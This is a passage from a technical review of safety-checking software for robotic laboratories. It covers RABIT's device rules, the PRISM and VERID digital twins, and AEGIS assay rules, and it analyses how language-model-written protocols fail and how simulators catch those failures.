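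Chemical compatibility also needs its own rules. Mehr and colleagues describe rules for choosing a cleaning solvent but mention none that reject a dangerous reaction. Mixing vinegar and baking soda is harmless in an open beaker, but 10 g of baking soda with enough vinegar releases almost 3 liters of carbon dioxide, which could burst a sealed flask. Since XDL names every reagent and vessel, a laboratory could check each mixture against a reactivity table like BioScript's before compiling. To tell the beaker from the sealed flask, the software would also need a hardware graph that records which vessels have a vent.

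## RABIT: device rules and collision checks in a robotic chemistry laboratory

A hardware graph can show that a laboratory has a robot arm and a powder dispenser, but not whether the dispenser's door is open when the arm reaches inside. In the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, a dispenser's glass door broke because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues built software to prevent such accidents, which they describe in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024). RABIT checks commands, and researchers can also use it with a simulated arm to find faults before any real equipment moves.

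The laboratory's six-jointed arm carries vials between a dispenser for solids, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a hotplate and a thermoshaker, which heats and shakes samples. Students control all of these with short Python scripts. Before RABIT, the laboratory already had some safeguards, such as the hotplate's built-in temperature limit and a check in one script that blocks doses of more than 10 mg of solid. But a limit built into one device cannot prevent accidents between devices, and the checks programmers add by hand are scattered through the scripts and easy to leave out.

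### Devices, states and conditions

RABIT sorts the laboratory's equipment into four types.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Container | holds a substance, usually behind a stopper | vial |
| Robot arm | picks up, moves and places objects | the six-jointed arm |
| Dosing system | adds a substance to a container | powder dispenser |
| Action device | heats, stirs, shakes or spins, and is either active or inactive | hotplate |

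State variables describe the condition of each device. `deviceDoorStatus` is 1 when a door is open, and `robotArmHolding` is 1 when a gripper holds an object. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which must be true once it finishes. Picking up a vial requires `robotArmHolding` to be 0 and should change it to 1.

For each command in a script, the software does the following:

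```
state = status of all devices
for each command:
    if state does not meet the preconditions:    stop (invalid command)
    if the command moves an arm, and a simulator is available:
        if the simulated path hits something:    stop (invalid trajectory)
    expected = state, updated with the postconditions
    send the command
    actual = status of all devices
    if actual differs from expected:             stop (device malfunction)
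    state = actual
```

Comparing the expected and actual states can reveal faults in the hardware rather than the script. If a door jams when commanded to open, its status still shows it as closed, and the experiment stops before the arm moves. The comparison can only use what the devices measure. A vial has no sensor, so the software presumably has to rely on the record of earlier commands to track its contents.

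The Hein Lab preferred to stop immediately, but that isn't always the safest response. Wattoo and colleagues give the example of an arm that stops while holding a volatile substance and could then be bumped by somebody. They suggest that some situations need a fail-safe action instead. Safe-SDL, a proposed safety gate, would add continuous control while the equipment moves.

RABIT stops a script by raising a Python exception. This could be a weakness with AI-written code, because language models often wrap commands in code that catches every exception and carries on. RABIT would still block the dangerous command, but the script could continue with the next one unless the software also refused all commands after an alert. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory, operated by AI agents, that has a stricter rule for repeated faults. If the same fault occurs twice in a row,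 the robot cannot continue until a person attends to it. The laboratory's software saves the fault count to disk, so an agent cannot clear it by restarting the server.

### Where the rules came from

Wattoo and colleagues started from a record of 128,785 commands of 52 types, collected in the laboratory over three months and described in *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* (Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues, 2022). The tracing software used to collect them passed commands through a separate computer between the scripts and the devices, which added about 2 milliseconds to the response time. RABIT uses the same software to intercept commands.

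The recorded sequences suggested rules, such as that a door must open before an arm goes in. They also suggested that solids always go into a container before liquids, which seemed particular to this laboratory. Because a record of what people did cannot distinguish a safety requirement from a habit, the team consulted the chemists and followed their advice wherever it conflicted with the data. The team also looked through the experiment scripts for checks that programmers had already written.

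Gujarati and colleagues used the same data to try a statistical check that looks for unusual sequences of commands and needs no written rules. Using sequences of three commands, their model found all three abnormal experiments in a set of 25 but also flagged 4 of the 22 normal ones. Written rules take more work, but when a command breaks one, the software can report which condition failed.

RABIT has 11 general rules, meant for most self-driving laboratories, and four for the Hein Lab. Four of the general rules concern doors: an arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed, a door cannot close on an arm, and a device's door must be closed when the device starts and while it runs. An arm may move only to an unoccupied location and pick something up only with an empty gripper. An action device needs a container inside it, and the container must not be empty. For a transfer, neither container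 can have a stopper on, the source must have something in it, and the destination must have room. The last general rule sets a maximum for values such as temperature and stirring speed.

The Hein Lab's own four rules are more specific. One allows liquid into a container only if the container already holds solid. The other three allow a container into the centrifuge only if the container has a stopper, it holds both a solid and a liquid, and a red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

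Keeping these four separate is important when another laboratory adopts the software. In the PCR preparation, the wells are empty when the robot adds the master mix, so the rule about solids would reject the first transfer.

### The closed lid

The third fault in the PCR preparation is that a robot arm is sent to put a plate into a thermocycler whose lid is shut. In RABIT's terms, the thermocycler is an action device with a door, and an arm can move inside only if `deviceDoorStatus[thermocycler] = 1`. Here the value is 0, so the software stops the experiment before the arm moves.

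Adding a command to open the lid fixes the fault. The other door rules then require the arm to leave before the lid closes, and the lid to close before the heating cycles start. If a language model left out any of these steps, it would get an error at the first command that depended on the missing step.

Unlike Opentrons' analysis, RABIT can usually detect a lid that somebody closed by hand, because it compares the devices' actual status with their expected status after every command. If the lid closes while a command is running, the next comparison shows it closed instead of open.

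The published algorithm tests each command against the status it obtained after the previous one, so it can miss changes made between commands. If somebody closes the lid while the script is paused, the stored state still shows the lid open and the algorithm allows the arm to move. Querying the status again just before each test would remove most of this risk.

### Boxes in the arm's path

Most objects on the deck have no door, and an arm can hit any of them. The manufacturer's simulator predicts the arm's movements accurately, but it omits the surrounding equipment and lets the arm pass through walls and the platform it stands on.

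Wattoo and colleagues built an extended simulator that represents every device other than the robot arm as a stationary box. As the simulated arm moves, the software repeatedly compares the arm's position with the boxes' coordinates and raises an alert if the arm touches a box. Without a simulator, RABIT checks only whether the destination is free, so an arm could pass the check and still hit a centrifuge on the way.

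Boxes are quick to describe and compare, but they fit some equipment badly. A Hein Lab researcher who tried RABIT pointed out that the centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere. A hemisphere of radius r has a volume of 2πr³/3, about 52% of the volume of the smallest box around it (2r × 2r × r = 4r³). The software would therefore reject some safe paths through the empty part of the box. A smaller box would allow those paths but leave part of the centrifuge unprotected. *PRISM* instead uses a physics engine to detect collisions.

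A second arm is harder to represent because it moves. Each arm also measures positions in its own coordinate system, so the software has to convert the positions to a common system before comparing them. Wattoo and colleagues tried this on a testbed with two inexpensive arms from different manufacturers. They converted the coordinates with a transformation matrix, a standard way to rotate and shift them, and the calculated positions were wrong by 3 cm on average.

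The average error of 3 cm is more than the width of three columns of a 96-well plate. If the software calculates a 2 cm gap between two grippers, they may be touching. Adding a 3 cm margin to each arm would not be enough, because some errors are larger than the average. Wattoo and colleagues attribute the problem to the arms' low precision and the different sizes of their grippers, so more precise arms might reduce the error.

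The team decided to keep the arms apart instead. One method lets only one arm move at a time, while the other stays in a fixed resting position and is treated as a box. The second method puts a virtual wall between the arms, so both can move at once on their own sides. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, from Systopia, the UBC computing laboratory that built the testbed, describes workflows of both kinds.

Both methods restrict what the laboratory can do. If each arm has 10 minutes of work, taking turns increases the total time from 10 minutes to 20. A wall avoids the delay, but one arm can no longer pass a vial directly to the other.

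### Sixteen dangerous edits

Wattoo and colleagues first broke each rule on purpose, in the simulator or on the testbed, and RABIT detected every violation. These tests showed that the rules worked as written, but not that they covered the mistakes people make.

For a harder test, the researchers asked a collaborator to act as an inexperienced programmer and put bugs into working scripts. The collaborator could change coordinates and delete or reorder commands, but could not touch the equipment. The testbed used cardboard models and toys instead of real devices, so a collision would do little harm. In one workflow that Systopia describes for the testbed, three of the ten steps only open or close the dispenser's door, and a programmer could easily forget one of them.

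The collaborator made 16 edits that could have caused harm. RABIT detected 8 of them at first, 12 after the team modified the software, and 13 (81%) with the extended simulator.

The first result is the most informative, because the team improved RABIT after seeing which bugs it had missed and then retested it on the same bugs. If the edits were a random sample of programming mistakes, catching 8 out of 16 (50%) would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%, but one person chose them all. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their rates as the chance of catching a mistake in ordinary use.

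They also sorted the bugs by the damage each could cause.

| Possible damage | Edits | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the arm's platform or inexpensive objects | 6 | 4 |
| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT detected all six of the most serious bugs, which is encouraging because these are the ones a laboratory most needs to stop. But the detections in the breakdown add up to 12, the score after the modifications but without the extended simulator, so the breakdown does not show how many of the six RABIT detected at the first attempt.

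RABIT raised no false alarms in any of the tests, but these covered only a few workflows, so it might raise some in a laboratory with more varied experiments. Staff at UBC's Berlinguette Lab, which Wattoo and colleagues also visited, had given up safety sensors because the sensors might malfunction or raise frequent false alarms.

### Why RABIT missed some of them

One of the missed bugs sent an arm to a spot near the vial rack while the other arm was still there. RABIT had no common coordinates for the two arms, so it did not detect the collision. Making the arms take turns prevents such collisions.

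Another bug lowered a pickup coordinate from 0.10 to 0.08. RABIT detected the danger when the gripper was empty, but a vial held in the gripper hit the platform and broke before any alert. The software had not included the length that a held vial adds to the arm. After the team corrected this, RABIT detected such collisions.

A third problem arose because one arm skips moves to positions it can't reach, without reporting an error. Suppose the arm has to go from A to C by way of B to avoid an obstacle. If a typing error puts B out of reach, the arm travels straight from A to C and into the obstacle. RABIT detected this only with the extended simulator. The other arm raised an error and stopped, which is much safer. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (2026) describes a system that likewise rejects moves that are out of reach or would cause a collision. If a move would cause a collision,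 the system also names the component in the way.

RABIT also missed experiments that continued without a vial. In one case the script left out the pickup, and in another it opened and closed the gripper in the wrong order. Wattoo and colleagues explain that the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored the arm. This fully explains the second case, because all the commands ran and the record would show a vial in the gripper. The first case is harder to explain, because the published rules allow an arm to place an object only if `robotArmHolding` is 1, and a script with no pickup should leave it at 0.

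Later systems look for the vial directly or require somebody to confirm the setup. In *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a mobile robot stops at a fixed viewpoint before it handles anything, photographs the target and measures vapors in the air. If an image classifier finds a hazard, another AI model identifies it, and the robot waits for a person if the problem is unsafe. Veeramani and colleagues report no missed hazards and no false alarms in staged tests. More simply, *La Agente Óptima* refuses to start an experiment until a technician has completed the setup, and rejects any robot that has no vials.

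### The cost of setting it up

Checking RABIT's rules takes about 0.03 seconds per command, or 1.5% of the running time. The extended simulator adds about 2 seconds per command, which more than doubles the running time. For a script of 100 commands, checking takes about 3 seconds without the simulator and more than three minutes with it. Most of the delay comes from the simulator's graphical display, which the team planned to bypass.

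Describing the laboratory takes far longer. Wattoo and colleagues gave a Hein Lab researcher half an hour of training and asked them to fill in the configuration files, which list each device's type, position, doors and commands. Filling them in took about three hours, and the team spent around four more finding and correcting errors before a workflow could run. The researcher said they could not have done it without help, though they expected maintenance to be fairly simple.

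One error was a minus sign in place of a plus sign in a location. If a hotplate stands 25 cm to the right of the arm and the file lists its position as −25 cm, its box appears to the left of the arm, 50 cm from the real hotplate. RABIT would then stop the arm from entering an empty area and let it run into the hotplate. Other errors broke the file's syntax and caused RABIT to misread some of the device information.

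The test with 16 edits did not measure this risk because the team made sure beforehand that the configuration had no deliberate errors. Wattoo and colleagues suggest defining more strictly what each field may contain. That would catch a wrong sign only where every valid coordinate is positive, but an arm in the middle of a deck has equipment on both sides, so valid coordinates can be negative. A laboratory could also move the arm slowly to a known point on each device and compare its position with the one in the file.

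With the configuration corrected, the researcher tried several unsafe actions, including lowering the arm into the vial rack and dosing more solid than a vial could hold. RABIT detected them all. The researcher recommended it for training new students and for changing workflows, but wanted it to be more adaptable before using it on complex systems. For example, RABIT allows only one command for each action, but the laboratory's arm has several commands for moving.

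Most of the equipment in the Berlinguette Lab fitted the four device types, so the general rules should transfer reasonably well. Each laboratory still has to enter its own positions, doors and commands. An AI agent could fill in much of the file, but, as with XDL's hardware graph, it should not be able to change it afterwards.

### Later rule systems

Some of the Hein Lab's later software checks workflows in a more limited way. *IvoryOS* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a web interface that lets scientists build experiments by dragging steps into order or having a language model translate a written description. Zhang and colleagues used it on six robotic platforms. The software validates a workflow before running it and checks that the language model's steps match functions the equipment provides. A command to move the arm into a closed dispenser could pass that check, because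 the function exists.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line system that lets AI agents operate laboratory equipment. Before sending a command, the system checks its name, its required inputs, and the type and range of each value. These checks do not cover whether a door is open. The system's main protection is that agents can use only commands that engineers have written and reviewed, and cannot change that code during an experiment. Engineers could include a door check in a command, but they would have to think of it for each device.

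*LabEvolver* (2026) is closer to RABIT. It checks whether each action is well formed, fits the experiment's progress, and is physically possible in the current state. It blocks an arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is holding a test tube, as RABIT's empty-gripper rule would. When it blocks an action, it gives the AI agent a structured description of the violation so that the agent can make a new plan.

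All of these systems need somebody to write the rules. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this in *LabGuard*, using a language model to turn written safety instructions into command checks. Given a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), the model identifies the two substances, the actions that could combine them, and the condition to test. The software then blocks a robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other.

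Yang and colleagues tested the checks on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones.

| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught | Safe scenarios rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct encodings | 54 of 70 | 4 of 30 |
| Language model's translations | 41 of 70 | 7 of 30 |

Translation errors therefore account for 13 of the misses. The other 16 needed checks that the software lacked, such as tracking the heat a reaction gives off. The tests ran entirely in simulation, without the sensor noise and calibration errors of a real laboratory, such as the 3 cm discrepancy between RABIT's two arms.

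## PRISM: simulating a multi-robot workcell in a digital twin

A workcell is a group of instruments that share plates under one control program. A protocol for a workcell can fail even if each instrument can carry out its own steps. Two plates may need the same instrument at once, or a robot arm may reach into an instrument whose lid is shut. Commercial software has long simulated the timing of such protocols. PRISM, which researchers at Argonne National Laboratory presented in January 2026, adds a three-dimensional model of the equipment.

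### Simulating the schedule

The simulator in VWorks, Agilent's automation software, finds deadlocks and idle equipment by working through the schedule with an estimated time for each action. It doesn't calculate how a robot travels. The simulator assumes that a move by Agilent's BenchCel robot takes 4, 10 or 16 seconds, depending only on the speed setting, and the default time for a task is 5 seconds. Users can enter their own estimates or run the protocol with empty labware so the software can measure average times.

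Simulations with poor time estimates can miss queues. If an instrument needs 60 seconds per plate but the simulation still uses the default of 5, it underestimates the instrument's working time over 20 plates by 20 × 55 = 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes. It may show every plate moving on immediately when most would have to wait, which matters if an enzyme reaction continues during the wait.

VWorks has three levels of simulation. Only the slowest level queries each device's software to confirm that every move is physically possible, so a protocol can pass at a faster level and fail at the slowest. If a protocol uses a disabled device that has no substitute, VWorks warns the user and, if the user agrees, skips the steps that need the device and simulates the rest. A simulated PCR protocol could therefore finish without its thermocycling step.

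### Names, actions and arguments

PRISM's workcell has an Opentrons OT-2, a robot arm, a plate sealer, a peeler that removes the seals, a thermocycler and a plate reader. Language models first turn a scientist's request into a plan in English. A model then converts the plan into a Python file for the OT-2 and a list of actions for the whole workcell. The correct list for the PCR has 18 actions. The first does all the pipetting, and the other 17 move the plate and operate the other instruments.

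The list goes first to MADSci, the laboratory's control software. *MADSci* (Lewis, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a modular toolkit for autonomous laboratories. The software checks that every required field is present, that each robot exists in the workcell and offers the requested action, and that the arguments match the action's parameters. Its predecessor, WEI, had a function that compared each step with the device's own description. These are static checks, much like the name checks in CLAIRify's verifier.

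According to MADSci's documentation, the software also raises an error if a parameter has neither a value nor a default. Before a protocol starts, the scheduler checks that the necessary devices and resources are available. Users can attach further conditions to a step, but they have to anticipate which ones are needed.

MADSci stores a separate description of each location for every device that uses it. One example in the documentation gives the same sample position as x, y and z coordinates for a robot arm and as well A1 of a plate for a liquid handler. If somebody moves the plate and updates only one entry, both entries remain valid, but the two devices will go to different places.

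An instruction to put a plate into a shut thermocycler still passes all the checks on names and arguments.

### Building the twin

The Argonne team built a digital twin in Omniverse, NVIDIA's 3D simulation platform, to detect such errors. The team obtained design models of the robots from manufacturers and public collections. These models were static shapes, so the team measured the joints of the real robots, added matching joints to the models, and defined the surfaces that can collide. They then measured the laboratory and arranged the virtual robots to match.

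MADSci controls both the twin and the real workcell. For the twin, the team replaced only the modules that connect MADSci to each robot, so that commands go to the simulation. The same software still validates commands, puts them in order and handles errors, and the team did not have to imitate every manufacturer's communication protocol. But a fault in one of the replaced modules won't appear until the real run, and a fault in MADSci could affect both runs, as with Opentrons' simulator.

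The simulation applies three kinds of check as the protocol runs:

1. A physics engine looks for collisions. It ignores expected contact, such as a gripper closing on the plate it is meant to lift.
2. The software projects a virtual ray to find out whether a plate is where the arm expects one. It also reports an error if the arm tries to put down a plate it isn't holding.
3. The software tests whether the arm can reach the requested position without exceeding the limits of its joints.

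When a check fails, MADSci stops the run as it would in the laboratory. The language model receives a message in English that names, for example, the two objects that collided, and writes a new version.

The virtual robots did not have to be in exactly the right places because the real ones move only between predefined positions. A standard plate is about 128 mm long and 85 mm wide, so if the arm holds it turned by 90 degrees, the plate sticks out by about 21 mm on each side. A digital twin with an error of a few millimeters will still detect this mistake, or a plate hitting a closed lid. It can't confirm that the arm's stored position for the thermocycler is correct to within a millimeter, so someone has to check that on the real robot.

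### Six models and a closed lid

The team gave six language models the same English plan for a PCR. GPT-5 produced a correct list of actions on the first attempt. The other five (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three versions of Gemini 2.5) failed to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting the plate. Newer models have superseded all six, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

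*PRISM* describes the errors as omitted commands, but its comparison of the drafts shows that four of the five models did include them, one step too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5's draft has this sequence, slightly simplified:

```
transfer      exchange station to thermocycler
open          thermocycler
close         thermocycler
run_program   thermocycler, program 5
```

A check that only looked for an "open" command would accept this draft.

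Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both lids after one error message and passed on the second simulation run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the lid mentioned in the message. Because the simulation stops at the first collision, the error with the other lid appeared only in the second run, and these models passed on the third. A model that fixes one instance at a time could need 11 runs for a protocol with ten instances of the same mistake. The simulated robots also move in real time, so each run takes much longer than an Opentrons analysis.

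The models made this mistake even though the prompt included a rule to open both instruments before inserting a plate. RABIT's door rules would catch the mistake without any geometry. The prompt also included rules against turning a plate during a direct transfer and against putting it in an occupied position, which cover the other physical errors *PRISM* reports. A digital twin should be most useful for collisions that nobody thought to write a rule about, but these tests didn't include a clear example of one.

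The third version from the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, passed every check in the simulation but did not remove the plate's seal before the fluorescence reading. The arm can put a sealed plate into the reader without hitting anything, so the twin did not reject it. A researcher noticed the omission and typed an error message by hand, and the model then added the missing step. The English plan included peeling the plate, so software that compared the list of actions with the plan could also have caught the error.

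The team also simulated Cell Painting, a method that stains parts of cells with fluorescent dyes. All six models passed the simulation on the first attempt, mainly because the protocol needs less coordination between robots. The researchers did not run the protocol in the laboratory, which had no automated plate washer or suitable microscope.

A PCR protocol from PRISM ran on the real workcell without anyone intervening between steps. Both wells with template DNA gave a strong signal, both controls stayed at the background level, and the readings were consistent with those from a PCR prepared by hand. This shows that an accepted protocol can work. It doesn't give a rate of false alarms, since nobody tried the rejected protocols, which could have damaged the robots.

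### A model reviewing its own protocol

The Argonne team tested whether a language model could find these errors by rereading its protocol, which would avoid the work of setting up a simulation. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a plan that was faulty from the start. The plan processed two plates in succession and left both in the plate reader, which has room for only one.

The model's first draft kept this conflict. It also left the thermocycler and the reader closed and moved some plates in the wrong orientation. When the researchers asked for a review, the model detected that two plates could not share the reader and moved the first one to the exchange station, where the arm puts a plate down to change its grip. This blocked the second plate, which had to pass through the same station. After another request, the model found the new conflict and sent the first plate back to the OT-2.

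The model solved the scheduling problem but missed simpler physical errors. In its final review, it marked the protocol as ready to run, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed instruments and some plates were still the wrong way round.

That is a good reason not to accept a model's own approval as a safety check, but it comes from one conversation with one model about one plan. *PRISM* concludes that a mid-range model without simulation did no better than a weak model with simulation, but a single trial cannot support that conclusion. The test also did not include a run in which the same model received the simulation's errors for the same plan.

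The prompt may have contributed to the orientation mistakes. The one published for the earlier PCR test includes a sample protocol that breaks the prompt's own rules by moving a plate directly from a "wide" position on the OT-2 to a "narrow" one in the sealer. If the researchers reused this material, they gave the model an example of the error.

PRISM's planning stage gives some broader evidence about written criticism. Five models planned the pipetting for the PCR and revised their plans for up to three rounds, either alone or with separate models acting as critic and validator. GPT-5 reached a correct plan in all four combinations of model setup and prompt, while the other four models did so in only one of 16 cases. However, many of their remaining errors concerned the required wording of a step, which would not endanger a robot. GPT-5 also had an advantage in the scoring, because the other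 plans were compared with one of its own, which a biologist had approved.

### Liquids and reactions

PRISM's twin doesn't simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology, so a researcher still reviews every protocol that passes. Of the five faults in the PCR preparation described earlier, the twin would detect only the thermocycler's closed lid. It would miss the master mix running out, because the plate would still follow the same path. Detecting the contaminated control would take assay rules, such as those in AEGIS.

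Other recent digital twins include more of the experiment. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal et al., 2026) simulates a chemistry laboratory in which robots handle liquids and powders. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) presents VERID, Google's twin for a liquid-handling workcell. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao et al., 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build the twin.

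| System | Movement | Liquids | Heat and reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | collisions, reach, missing plates | none | none |
| MATTERIX | collisions, gripping, pouring | particles that flow | heat transfer, and reactions the user specifies |
| VERID | deck geometry, tip spacing, lids | volumes and liquid heights | compatibility rules only |
| Self-Building Labs | collisions, planned paths | volumes, and arrival times in tubing | none described |

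A more detailed model can predict more, but each prediction needs a comparison with a real run.

### MATTERIX against real experiments

MATTERIX combines a physics engine with a second program that simulates processes the engine can't, such as heating and reactions. Darvish and colleagues tested it by having a real robot arm follow the simulated one. A camera located the objects, and the software updated the digital twin to match.

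The arm picked up a beaker and placed it on a hotplate in 9 of 12 trials. Darvish and colleagues attribute the three failures to causes including errors in the beaker's estimated position, poor camera calibration, and differences in size between real objects and their models. Even a simple movement that works in the twin can therefore fail on the bench.

The arm also poured water successfully in 9 of 10 trials. It delivered 59.6 ± 7.9 mL from a beaker holding about 102 mL, whereas the simulated robot delivered 61.3 ± 4.4 mL from 100 mL. The averages were close, but the real pours varied nearly twice as much. If a protocol needed between 50 and 70 mL, about 3% of simulated pours would miss that range, compared with about 21% of real ones, assuming that the ± figures are standard deviations and the volumes follow a normal distribution. Ten pours are too few to make these percentages precise,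 but a check based on the simulation alone would underestimate how often real pours miss the range.

In another case the twin raised a false alarm. The simulated beaker fell off the table while the real one stayed on, because the simulated table was the wrong size.

The chemistry comparison used a reaction between hydrogen peroxide and iodide, which turns dark when starch is present. The simulated reaction ran faster than the real one. A user supplies the reaction, its rate and the temperature range in which it can happen, and MATTERIX calculates how the amounts change. Because the software relies on these inputs rather than working out reaction rates from the molecules involved, it can't discover a dangerous reaction that nobody entered. It also does not yet simulate gases.

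In one demonstration, MATTERIX models the reaction of ethanol with hydroiodic acid as an S<sub>N</sub>1 reaction, in which the slowest step involves only one molecule. Chemists would normally expect ethanol to react by the S<sub>N</sub>2 mechanism, in which iodide takes part in the slowest step, so adding more iodide speeds up the reaction. The simulation will run with whichever mechanism the user chooses, but the two give different results if the amount of acid changes.

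Most other laboratory simulators from 2025 and 2026 are meant to train and test robot-control software rather than check a particular protocol. *LabUtopia* (2025) has 30 tasks that involve physical handling and chemical reactions, and *Pipette* (2026) covers biomedical work. *LabDex* (2026) has matching real and simulated versions of its platform, which makes it easier to find out whether a skill learned in simulation works on the real platform.

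*Labference* (2026) tests whether a robot adapts when an action turns out differently from the plan. In its weighing task, a system driven by a GPT model chose the correct weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. A simulation before the run can't predict such a drop, so the twin needs the actual outcome from the laboratory before it checks the next action.

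### VERID and the state of the deck

VERID handles this by keeping a record of the workcell from one protocol to the next. It extends PyLabRobot's trackers, which otherwise last only as long as a single program. Before each block of commands, the software copies the current record, runs the block on the copy, and sends the block to the robot only if the simulated run succeeds. The simulation is quick because it skips through incubations. It would find the shortage of master mix in the PCR preparation if the starting volume was right.

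The record also helped when a communication failure stopped a run partway through. VERID still had the state of every well for the three dyes already finished, so the AI agent in charge continued with the fourth instead of starting again.

While planning the same experiment, before the interrupted run, the agent had tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move because it calculated that the tips would span at least 72.0 mm, so the agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead. The rough geometry that was good enough for PRISM would have been too imprecise to detect this 0.8 mm difference.

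The rejection may have been a false alarm, however. The centers of adjacent tips are 9 mm apart, so those of the first and last are 7 × 9 = 63 mm apart. The 72 mm figure seems to allow 9 mm for each tip, but the end that enters the liquid is usually much narrower. With the row centered, the center of each outer tip would have been about 4 mm from the wall.

The alternative caused a problem because mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside seven of the tips, and the film later washed out into the wells. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its wells came out 28% to 47% weaker and the tip appeared to be faulty. Delley and colleagues report that the agent found the cause itself by repeating the mixing with a different tip left dry, which moved the weak result to that tip. VERID's simulation had missed the problem because it did not model liquid clinging to the inside of a tip.

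In another experiment, it also missed an error in a series of twofold dilutions. The robot pipetted at the bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, and carried about 70% of the dye forward at each step instead of 50%. Most of the dyes were diluted only 1.4- to 1.5-fold per step. At 1.45-fold, 11 steps would dilute the dye about 60 times instead of the intended 2,048. The volumes in VERID's record were still correct. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the full explanation by watching a video of the wells. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing at different heights brought the dilution to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step.

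These tests used only food coloring and water. VERID's chemical compatibility rules therefore had nothing dangerous to detect.

### A twin built from photographs

Configuration took hours for RABIT and is an obstacle for any digital twin. In Self-Building Labs, GPT-6 Astra does much of this work. It identifies equipment from photographs, looks for existing design models, and builds approximate ones from manuals when it finds none. It then compares views from a camera on the robot with the same views in the twin and adjusts the virtual equipment until the views match. For an existing flow-chemistry platform, the system built a twin and a model of 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes.

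As in PRISM, the simulated and real devices accept the same commands, and only the address changes. Bai and colleagues found that robots could often carry a plate along a simulated path without adjustment. Gripping and inserting the plate were harder because they require precision of about a millimeter, or finer for one instrument. The robot had to refine these movements on the real equipment, using cameras and force sensors.

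The team tested the whole system by making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. The OT-2 carried out 236 commands to prepare a 96-well plate, and the arm then took the plate to a sealer and a reader. Before the run, the software simulated the OT-2 protocol using the same software version as the robot. It also recorded a digital fingerprint of the approved file and would have rejected the file if it had changed.

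The fluid model gave the closest match between simulation and experiment. In 12 test runs lasting 5 to 10 minutes, the calibrated model predicted when liquid would reach a sensor to within 1.4 seconds. The tests used a single solvent with the reaction lamp off, so they checked flow timing but not chemistry.

A twin that is built automatically still needs to be checked. Bai and colleagues point out that collision checks cover only the geometry in the model, so an arm could still hit a cable that the agent left out. On the flow-chemistry platform, the camera could not show how deep a needle should go into a vial, and the agent needed the operator's guidance to find a safe depth.

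## AEGIS: checking whether the protocol suits the assay

A protocol can avoid every collision, stay within every volume limit and still produce meaningless data. An assay, a test that measures something in a sample, depends on comparisons between wells, and physical checks don't cover those comparisons. AEGIS, which Setty and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory presented in July 2026, covers them with assay rules, which are requirements that come from the type of experiment rather than the robot.

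A Bradford assay, for example, estimates how much protein a sample contains by comparing it with standards of known concentration. AEGIS requires the robot to pipette these standards from weakest to strongest. If residue makes up 1% of the liquid in a well, carrying it from a standard of 1,000 units to one of 100 raises the weaker standard by 9%. Carrying the same proportion of residue the other way lowers the stronger standard by only 0.9%. AEGIS also requires that control wells in a drug test never receive the drug. Opentrons' simulator accepts scripts that break either rule. PRISM's digital twin accepted a similar kind of error, a missing step to remove a seal.

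### A legal movement that spoils the control

The fourth fault in the PCR preparation is that a used tip carries template into the no-template control, which is meant to reveal contaminated reagents. PCR can at most double the DNA in each cycle, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into as many as 2³⁰, or about a billion. A used tip can easily carry more than one molecule. The control may then test positive even though the reagents are clean, and the scientist cannot tell whether the contamination came from the tip or the reagents.

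The solution is a fresh tip for each of the 24 additions of template or water. Reusing one tip but pipetting the water first would also keep the control clean, and would satisfy a rule that mentioned only the control. But the tip would still carry DNA from each sample to the next, and the clean control would make the results look trustworthy. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to consider what the control is for.

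### Why searching the text fails

Suppose `samples` is a list of the 23 template tubes and `wells` is a list of the 24 wells. A script for the OT-2 could make the additions with one command:

```
pipette.transfer(5, samples + [water], wells)
```

It could also use a loop:

```
for source, well in zip(samples + [water], wells):
    pipette.transfer(5, source, well)
```

Only the first script contaminates the control. Opentrons' *Complex Command Parameters* explains that the `new_tip` setting controls when the robot changes tips and defaults to "once", meaning once per command. The first script is a single command, so the robot uses the same tip for all 23 samples and then the water. The second script issues 24 commands, so the robot uses 24 tips.

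Neither script contains `new_tip`. A program that searches for the forbidden setting "never" would therefore accept both, and one that requires "always" would reject both. Adding "always" fixes the first script, but the related `distribute` command, which moves liquid from one well to several, uses a single tip even with that setting. A text search can therefore approve a script because it contains "always", even though the robot won't change tips.

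Setty and colleagues tried this kind of pattern matching, and it missed five errors. Catching four of them required following the program's logic. Examples include a loop that relied on the default tip setting and a reservoir chosen in a different function.

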